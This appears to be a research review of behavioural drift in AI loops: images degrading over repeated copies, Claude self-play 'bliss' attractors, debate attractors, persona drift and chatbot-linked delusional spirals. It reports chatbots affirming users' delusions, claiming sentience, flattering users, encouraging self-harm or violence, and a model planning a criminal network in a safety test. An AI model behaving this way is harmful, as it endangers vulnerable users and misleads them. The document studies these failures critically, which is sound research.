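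Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* describes an earlier series by Gene Kogan. Kogan started with the "distracted boyfriend" meme, in which a man walking with his girlfriend turns to look at another woman, and asked ChatGPT hundreds of times to show the same photo five seconds later. The first pictures continued the scene plausibly. By the end, the background had disappeared and everyone had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person. According to the essay, requests for exact copies ended the same way.

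Not every series ended in a caricature. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025) discusses one that began with a photograph of the actor Dwayne Johnson and became something like a modernist painting after 101 requests. All these cases are anecdotes. People are more likely to share a bizarre result than a dull one, and nobody knows how many other series ended without a caricature.

They also differ from a game popular in late 2023, in which users asked ChatGPT for a picture and then repeatedly told it to make the picture "more" relaxed, spicy or some other quality. Many of the series people shared ended with glowing figures or outer space. Because those users asked for escalation at every step, the results show how the model depicts extremes but are not evidence that it moves toward them unprompted. The users who asked for exact copies wanted no change, and Conde and colleagues'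 loop went from a beach photograph to a scene among planets without any request for intensity.

### Three explanations for the caricatures

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model has a slight bias toward showing diverse people, perhaps because developers responded to criticism that earlier systems drew almost everyone as white. A bias too small to notice in one picture could build up across a hundred. The essay argues that once everyone in the picture is Black, the bias can only exaggerate their features. It presents this explanation as conjecture and extends it to conversations between two copies of Claude.

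The last step of the argument also assumes that the model keeps pushing in the same direction however far the picture has already moved, as the simulated people did with messages about triclosan. Without that assumption, the loop need not end in a caricature, because a model that pushed pictures toward a certain mix of people would be expected to stop once it reached that mix.

Another possible cause is a shift in colour. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes a slight yellow cast in the model's pictures. If each copy adds a little more yellow, skin will gradually look darker, and the model might then redraw the hair and face to match. Restoring the original colours after every copy would test this. If the faces still changed, the tint could not be the main cause.

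The third explanation is compression. Many image-editing models convert a picture into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent, change those numbers and then convert them back into pixels. The second conversion does not exactly reverse the first, so each round trip loses detail and can shift colours.

Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà-VAE*, separated this loss from changes made by the editor. They ran FLUX.2 [klein], a recent image editor, ten times in a row on each of 120 pictures, telling it each time to change nothing. They then measured how different the results looked from the originals, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.41 with the standard system and 0.34 when they passed the latent directly from one step to the next, without any conversion in between, so most of the change came from the editor.

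They then built a correction for each source of error. Fixing only the conversion reduced the difference to 0.35, fixing only the editor's changes reduced it to 0.32, and fixing both reduced it to 0.16. The fixes work better together because the second one restores parts of the previous picture that have barely changed, including any damage the conversion has already done to them.

Given these results, compression probably doesn't fully explain the caricatures, though ChatGPT's image generator may work differently from FLUX.2. Compression loss also doesn't explain why a face would change in one particular direction. A bias in the generator, a consistent colour shift, or both could cause this.

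### Image models in 2026

Newer models still degrade pictures when they copy their own output. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to make an exact replica 100 times in a row, starting from each of 12 images that included a skyscraper, a misty forest and a plate of dumplings. The damage was obvious after five to ten copies. Static-like noise spread across the pictures, and some turned green. In a grid of cartoon portraits, the eye colours fell from four to two, red and blue, within five steps.

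The type of damage depended on the model. Nano Banana 2 added wrinkles along the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 [dev] scattered dots over them, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects. These errors should have looked more alike if the models had all been converging on the same kind of typical picture.

Other experiments found changes in style as well as noise. In *MT Forcing* (2026), standard editors produced oversaturated light, harsh textures and exaggerated contrast by the eighth edit. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that areas outside the requested edits drifted toward the generator's usual texture and style, even when each picture looked realistic by itself. *MTEdit* (2026) found that visual defects grew over eight edits in most of the systems it compared, including closed commercial ones.

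These tests do not show whether current models still turn people into caricatures. Tang and colleagues left out photorealistic faces because distorted ones are unpleasant to look at. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) did test images of people, and found that with most methods the people looked less like themselves as the edits accumulated. That could happen whether or not different faces were changing in the same direction.

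Tang and colleagues tried several remedies for the noise. Telling the model to remove it did not help, and neither did keeping all the earlier pictures in one conversation, where the model could have gone back to a clean version. Having the model extract the colours and outlines separately and rebuild the picture from them removed the noise but changed the content. Libman and colleagues' correction preserves a picture well when edits are small, but it weakened all six of the whole-picture edits they tried and almost completely undid a change of style.

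Automatic quality measures often failed to detect the damage. Of the 23 measures that Tang and colleagues tested, 21 gave at least some degraded pictures better scores than cleaner ones. On one widely used measure, where lower is better, a picture's score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies, although the picture was visibly full of noise. Mentions of noise or other defects first appeared in the model's reasoning summaries only after an average of 20 to 37 copies, depending on the image.

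## Conversations between two language models

In self-play, where a model talks to a copy of itself, a short instruction starts the conversation and no person steers it after that.

The best-known result from this set-up appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety and capability report, for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own nature. They then moved to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

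One conversation began with a polite suggestion to compare experiences as AI models. Midway through, one copy wrote that the other's words brought "tears to metaphorical eyes". Near the end, the messages contained little more than "Namaste", folded-hands emoji and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". The copies often drew on Buddhist ideas but hardly ever mentioned supernatural beings.

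Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times each on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total.

The card's 90–100% figure describes the early discussions of consciousness. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations moved on to spiritual themes. People often quote the figure as the rate of spiritual bliss. For example, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts that rate at about 100%. The rate does seem to have been high, since Bowman and Fish say in *Claude Finds God*, an interview about the finding, that nearly every conversation took the same path.

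### Endings and tasks

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual language, emoji or silence. The later phases therefore appeared when the program kept requesting messages after the models would have stopped.

The bliss state also appeared in some conversations that had a purpose. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Opus 4 received a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, where an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops. By the end it was writing lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." The spiritual language became more intense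 as the harmful content disappeared.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. For each model, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns, using different wordings of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Claude Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state in 32% of its conversations, and models from the 4.5 generation onward never did.

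Conversations between newer models ended differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of conversations, respectively. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. In one of them, two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word, the other thanked it for this "real gift", and a turtle emoji followed. The program required a reply every time, so neither copy could stay silent.

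Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Part of this drop may be due to how Anthropic divided the topics, because half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about uncertainty. This was usually the model's uncertainty about its own experiences, a subject close to consciousness.

Emoji use fell and then rose again across newer models. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Opus 4.5 used 0.2, but Opus 4.6 ended most of its conversations in emoji.

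The 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things, so the drop from 90–100% to 32% to zero is not a single trend. The 2025 figure counts conversations that discussed consciousness at any point, whereas the 2026 figures count how conversations ended. Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the bliss state. In 2025, the definition included silence and exchanges of emoji. In 2026, it required long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and Anthropic counted single emoji and blank messages as separate endings. A conversation that went from cosmic unity to silence would therefore fit the 2025 description but might not count toward the 32%. The 13% figure is not directly comparable either, because it comes from tests with tasks and up to 50 turns. The contrast between Opus 4.1 and the later models is more reliable, because Anthropic ran them all in the same way.

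Even so, the bliss state may not have disappeared from newer models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) ran self-play conversations of 60 messages with six models. Four went through the bliss phases: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the generation in which Anthropic found no bliss endings. Both results could be right, because a conversation can go through the phases and then end in some other way. The two sets of conversations may also have differed in length, since 60 messages could count as 30 turns or 60.

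Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, one for Claude Opus 5 in July and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. None lists a section on self-interaction in its table of contents, so the April comparison remains the main one across Claude models.

### Whether the conversations become harmful

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how models responded to dangerous scientific requests after a self-play conversation had ended. The models gave safe responses more often than they did without the conversation, and the bliss state produced the most aligned responses. This suggests that a model can drift far from its usual style without becoming more dangerous. However, a model that answers a request for a poison with a blessing would probably be scored as safe even if it had not recognised the danger.

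Other end states are less benign. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes 30-turn conversations that began with prompts such as "talk about anything". A commenter pointed out that the published analysis of Grok 4.1 Fast recorded escalating pornographic content in some conversations. The author replied that this was unusual and mostly specific to Grok.

Many of the other conversations ended dully. Two copies of GPT-5.2 designed a career-planning form called a "Growth Contract", and by version 3.1 they were asking each other to fill in details about a job that neither had. When a reader tried the same set-up with GPT-4o, the copies wrote long guides to "stakeholder engagement", each expanding on the last. These examples come from a small number of conversations, so they show that end states vary but not how often each occurs.

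### Debates on twenty topics

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. In each 20-turn debate, one speaker had to support a position and the other had to oppose it. Some debates paired copies of one model, and others paired different models.

Ko and Geiping list ten models in their methods and report separation scores for eight. Seven took part in the mixed debates, the same number given in the abstract. The eighth model with a score, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, and for only ten turns.

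They converted every reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so that they could compare debates about different things. They treated a model's final reply in each debate as its endpoint. To measure whether each model had its own region of endpoints, they calculated a basin separation score:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_B D(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

$W(A)$ is the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and their centre. $D(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of another model, B. The formula uses the model B that gives the smallest $D(A,B)$.

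The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as evidence that a model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest rival. But the formula can't give a score below 1. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets of endpoints, then

$$D(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ gives a value of at least 1. Two models whose endpoints had the same centre and spread would both score 2, even though there would be no separation between them.

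Four of the eight models scored below 2. For each of these four, the nearest other model was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were tightly clustered. On average, Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer to the centre of each model's region than that model's own endpoints were.

The table shows these scores and two other measures. Topic spread is the distance between a model's replies on different topics at the end, divided by the same distance at the first turn. Pull is how far a model moved toward its partner's usual endpoint in mixed debates, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

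| Model | Separation score | Topic spread | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

The evidence that the models differ at all is better. Endpoints clustered by model more than they would with random labels, though only weakly (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1). The models' average paths started close together and then moved apart. They still moved apart when Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral "discussants", so the assigned roles did not create the differences. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, the debates reached similar regions each time.

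For five of the eight models, however, topic spread was above 1, meaning that debates on different topics ended further apart than they began. An attractor should bring different starting points closer together. Only Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 showed this convergence on the full measure. The other five seem to show recognisable habits on every topic without ending every debate in the same place.

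### How one model influences another

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints that two models reach on a topic in self-play, and let $m$ be A's endpoint when it debates B. Ko and Geiping define the pull on A as

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

This measures only movement along the line from A's endpoint to B's. Movement in any other direction does not count.

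Claude Haiku moved the least, covering about 27% of the distance to its partners' endpoints on average. Its partners generally moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward them. This difference was clear with four of its five partners but too small to be reliable with Qwen. It was largest with Nemotron, at 0.54. The final replies of Haiku and Nemotron were only 4% closer together than in self-play, because the models also moved in other directions. Across all the pairs, the distance between endpoints shrank by 24% on average.

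Ko and Geiping describe GPT-4.1 nano as the most malleable model, but it appears in only one mixed pair, with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. It may be less malleable with other partners. Random variation can also inflate any model's measured pull toward its partner. If a self-play debate happened to end at an unusual point, a new debate would probably end closer to the model's average, and some of that movement could be in the partner's direction. Repeating the self-play debates and measuring the pull between runs would show how much of it arises without a partner's influence.

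Haiku's influence also showed in the text. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones, Haiku repeatedly turned from the policy to the structure of the conversation. Its other partners also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. In Anthropic's April comparison, copies of Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself in half of their open-ended exchanges, which supports the idea that this is a stable habit of Haiku's.

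As the debates went on, speakers became more agreeable and less cautious. Average agreement, scored by an AI judge from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few. Hedging, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.39 to 0.10. The models' vocabulary also shrank. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive replies rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 means identical wording.

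The models' opinions did not become steadily more extreme, at least as measured by a questionnaire each model answered after every turn. When the models had no assigned side, each settled at its own level of support. In the mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral views, while Grok kept a strong view. The models' style could therefore become more confident and repetitive without their opinions becoming more extreme.

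### A small bias that accumulates

Astral Codex Ten explains the bliss state the same way it explains the caricatures in repeated images. Claude may have a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and spirituality, too slight to notice when it answers a question about flatworm genetics. In a conversation with another Claude, nothing corrects this tendency, so it builds up.

If this is right, the bias should be measurable in single replies, grow over the conversation and differ between models that end in different places. The gradual move from philosophy to gratitude and then to near-silence fits this explanation, as does the early end of conversations that the models could leave, since those conversations had less time to drift. But the bias toward discussing consciousness was not small in this setting. Typical opening messages from Claude Opus 4 already included questions about the other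 model's experience, so accumulation is needed only to explain the later phases.

In single replies to a survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, all eight models chose answers describing a highest state of consciousness that transcends the ego. Two of them, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3, were not among the four models that went through the bliss phases, so the shared answer cannot explain why only some models did. Because the models had to choose from given answers, the survey also does not measure how readily they raise the subject themselves.

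As with the caricatures, a small bias leads to an extreme only if it keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose a conversation starts at 0.1 on a scale of spirituality from 0 to 1. If every reply adds 0.02, the conversation reaches 0.7 after 30 turns and keeps rising. If every reply instead moves it a tenth of the way toward 0.3, the model's preferred level, the first reply also adds 0.02, so the two biases look identical at first. But later replies add less, and the conversation reaches only 0.29 after 30 turns and never passes 0.3. The opinions in Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions behaved more like the second bias, which shows that self-play does not amplify every tendency.

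### The trained character

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the bias comes from Claude's character. Anthropic presumably trained the model to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. According to the essay, a model acquires such traits together by imitating the kind of person who has them, so it also picks up that person's other interests. The essay describes the result in Claude's case as "kind of a hippie".

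On this account, conversations between models with different training should end differently, and a developer should be able to change how a model's conversations end by changing its character. The differences between Claude, GPT and Grok support this, as does the change between Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation. Those Claude models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of character training.

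Causes specific to Claude less easily explain the bliss phases in Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. These phases may occur because developers are all training similar friendly assistants. Newer models may also have learned the pattern from Claude transcripts and articles about them, which have been online since 2025. Researchers could test this second explanation by running self-play with models whose training data ends before May 2025.

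Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with the version trained as an assistant. The assistant version rated the world as less alive and intentional, which complicates the account further. In that model, at least, assistant training seems to have lowered the ratings for a belief that one might associate with mysticism.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* proposes almost the opposite, that a long, strange conversation may erode the assistant character and bring back the behaviour of the base model. It reports conversations between OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. Versions from early in fine-tuning repeated tokens much as the base model did, and later versions were more coherent.

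A reader checked how much the transcript files shrank when compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, files from the first stage of fine-tuning shrank by factors of 17 to 54, and those from later stages by 15 to 17. This fits the author's description. But for a smaller OLMo 3 model, the factor rose from 22 to 46 during the first stage, so more fine-tuning did not always reduce repetition.

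The theory also fits some models better than others. GPT-5.2's planning forms and Mythos Preview's polite farewells still read like an assistant's writing. Other researchers have measured how far models depart from the assistant character, using an internal direction they call the Assistant Axis.

### Agreement between the speakers

Another explanation is that the speakers amplify each other. If one copy praises an idea and makes it slightly grander, and the other does the same, the language will intensify regardless of the topic. If this is right, a partner who objects or changes the subject should interrupt the process, and two different models should escalate together if both are agreeable.

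*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. The models began with the nature of consciousness and kept elaborating on it in increasingly ornate phrases, such as "consciousness giggling at itself". This kind of escalation can therefore happen between different models as well as between copies of one model.

Agreement also rose in Ko and Geiping's debates, even though the instructions gave the speakers opposing views. Grok was the least agreeable model in self-play and also kept its strong opinion in mixed debates. These results are consistent with agreement causing the escalation, but they don't show that it does, since the length of the conversation could cause both. A direct test would be to instruct one speaker to disagree and keep everything else the same.

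Escalation can also occur without agreement. Mythos Preview's stories grew more elaborate even when the user wrote only "hi". The model may have treated each "hi" as encouragement, but the user never praised the stories or added to them.

Agreement also does not determine what the models talk about. Two agreeable models could intensify a conversation about tax law just as well as one about consciousness, so this explanation must also include a bias or a trained character to account for the subject.

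### The lack of an outside task

Open-ended self-play lacks the person who, in ordinary use, wants something from the model and responds when the answer is wrong or complete. Anthropic found that copies of Claude sometimes began by inventing a small task, but the task's structure faded within a few turns. The copies then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetitive loops.

If these endings occur because the models have no task, giving them one should make the endings rarer. The 13% rate in Anthropic's safety tests, compared with "most" open-ended conversations, is some evidence for this. But the model's partner in those tests was also different: an auditor trying to provoke particular behaviour. The lower rate could come from the task, the auditor's refusal to follow the model into spiritual language, or both.

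Having a task may not be enough to keep a conversation from looping or drifting. GPT-5.2 gave itself a practical project and still ended up in a loop, because the project required information that neither copy had. Ko and Geiping's speakers had a topic and opposing positions, but they drifted from it over the 20 turns. Both set-ups lacked someone or something outside the conversation that could supply missing information, reject a bad answer or confirm that the work was finished.

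## Long conversations with ordinary and vulnerable users

A chatbot's behaviour can also drift when nobody is trying to change it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied an early example, in which a chatbot gradually stops following its system prompt, the standing instruction a developer puts at the start of a conversation.

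Researchers gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and used a short program to check whether its answer followed its prompt. In 200 such conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on, and began to follow its partner's.

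Li and colleagues suggest that models follow the system prompt less as a conversation goes on because of attention decay. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token in its context a weight, and these weights add up to 1. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped with each new turn. This shows only that the prompt's share and the model's adherence to it decline together, and Li and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. Artificially raising the prompt's share helped the model follow the prompt, but this could help even if something else had caused the decline.

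### Characters that fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, over more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some dialogues consisted of questions about the character, and others of practical requests from real users. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, the first before the conversation began, and asked a set of test questions at each.

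The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster in the practical ones. The models' answers became more like those they gave with no character assigned, rather than becoming random. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two sets of answers. Larger models stayed in character better. Even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within the models' context limits.

Fading made the models safer in one respect. At the start, models playing a character complied with unsafe requests more often than they did by default, but this rate fell toward the default as the dialogues went on. But in the dialogues about the character, the models also came to refuse harmless requests more often. Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused it after 102 rounds.

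The user's messages in these dialogues came from a fixed list, so they did not depend on the model's replies. The experiment therefore shows how length and accumulated replies affect a character, but not how a user and a model might encourage each other.

### The Assistant Axis

The default is itself a character, the helpful assistant that developers create through training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and measured when the models moved away from it.

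They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. An AI judge discarded answers in which the model had not really taken on the role. For the remaining answers, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers that represent its intermediate calculations. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

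$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations $h$ onto $v$, written $\langle h, v\rangle$. High values mean the model is working much as it does by default. Roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant lie near the high end, and roles such as bard, ghost and sea monster lie near the low end.

The direction affects behaviour as well as describing it. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. When pushed strongly, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose, a style also seen in self-play between Claude models.

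To see which conversations cause such movement, the researchers had three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience had this effect.

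The movement may depend more on what the user says than on any change building up inside the model. The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen gave unethical advice while playing a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual position and then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. The influence of user messages could also explain why the fictional characters faded faster when users asked for practical help.

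A gradual change can still occur if the user's messages change gradually. Real users respond to what the model has just written, so the latest message may reflect much of the conversation's history.

### Position on the axis and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests. Openings further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Position therefore accounts for about 15–27% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

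The correlation shows that models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but not that natural drift makes models harmful. The models were far from the assistant end because the researchers had told them to play a role, and the role itself affects the answers. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demons gave more harmful answers. The test also did not follow a model as it moved over a long conversation.

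Activation capping, the researchers' remedy, stops the position from falling below a threshold $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle - c,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 10. If a reply's position is 7, the formula adds $3v$ and brings it back to 10. If its position is 12, nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop. The researchers chose the settings by comparing the same kinds of scores, which may make the trade-off look slightly better than it would be elsewhere. They did not measure the effect on fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave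 its default character.

The cap also changed some conversations that had gone wrong without such a trick. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap, Qwen responded more cautiously. In another, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, but with the cap it treated them as a sign of serious distress. These are selected examples, so they show that the cap can help but not how often it does.

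### Whether drift levels off, and whether reminders help

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift levels off. If it levels off at a tolerable level, a long conversation need not be worse than a moderately long one. The researchers compared three small or medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn, they measured how far each model's next-token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

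The divergence fluctuated around a steady level in tests of about eight to ten turns. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line relating the divergence at turn $t$, $D_t$, to its next change:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The level is the point where the line predicts no further change, $D = -a/b$, as with the attractors that Perez and colleagues estimated. For the smallest LLaMA model, reminders of the goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

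Ten turns is not many, and a negative slope is weak evidence because random error alone can produce one. An unusually high measurement will probably be followed by a lower one. The method would also miss any drift that the tested model shared with GPT-4.1, since both had the same conversation as input.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found that the ADHD symptoms models portrayed were still declining after 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four AI judges rated the symptoms visible in each part of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 54. The 1,200 conversations were divided equally among six conditions.

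Some conditions repeated the whole description of the student and others used a two-sentence reminder, either at fixed times or whenever the ratings had moved too far. In the last condition, another model read the ratings and wrote a specific correction. The table shows the average symptom ratings and how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating.

| Method | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
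|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear overall benefit. The content of the message mattered more, though the results may overstate how well specific corrections worked, because the model that wrote them had access to the same individual symptom ratings that the researchers then used to judge success. Its corrections might have produced the listed symptoms without producing a convincing student.

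The ratings can't fall below zero, so this drift must also level off eventually, but by then little of the student would remain. A plateau is therefore reassuring only if the behaviour there is acceptable.

### Reports of delusional conversations

Some people have developed delusions, or become more unwell, during heavy use of chatbots. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases begin with everyday use and move gradually into conversations in which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. The article uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the illness.

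Case reports cannot establish that using a chatbot contributed to a person's illness. Someone who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more because of the illness, and a report on one person cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Case reports also cannot show how common the problem is, because doctors and journalists write them when something has gone wrong and do not count the users who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

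Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. An AI annotator labelled each message using 28 categories and agreed with the majority of human raters on about 78% of a test sample.

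About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, though people who were already deeply involved may have written more romantic messages.

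The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence by hand. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts toward others, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. The article gives two figures, 33% and 17%, for the share in which the chatbot encouraged violence.

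None of these figures estimates the risk to an average user, because the researchers recruited people who felt harmed and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. To estimate frequency, researchers need a sample of ordinary conversations and a clear rule for which cases count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, offers such a rule. It reserves its most severe rating for cases such as sustained validation of paranoid or grandiose beliefs, in which the user rarely objects.

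### How user and chatbot influence each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 people, recruited largely through the same support group, to study who was influencing whom. In its statistical model, each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The study estimates this effect separately for each direction of influence.

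The table shows each effect's strength, the number of turns it takes to halve, and the average influence it had accumulated at any point. Strength and accumulated influence are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
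| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. Its strength started at 5.68 and fell to about 1.3 after one turn and 0.3 after two. A chatbot's effect on itself started much lower but was still about 0.7 after two turns, so repeated messages can build on one another. The average for a chatbot's effect on itself was high partly because chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, compared with 15% for users.

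This fits the earlier finding that a model's errors and habits spread through a conversation when its past replies stay in its context. It also suggests that flattery is only part of the problem, since a chatbot that has endorsed a false belief may keep endorsing it partly because this is consistent with its earlier replies.

A version of the statistical model in which chatbots had no effect on users fitted the logs significantly worse. But this shows only that delusional chatbot messages help predict later delusional user messages. If a conversation stays on one delusional subject for an hour, both speakers' messages will be related even if neither changes the other's mind. The labelling could also add to the measured effect, because the AI annotator saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one. An experiment that encouraged real users' delusions would give stronger evidence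 but would be unethical.

### Replays and simulated users

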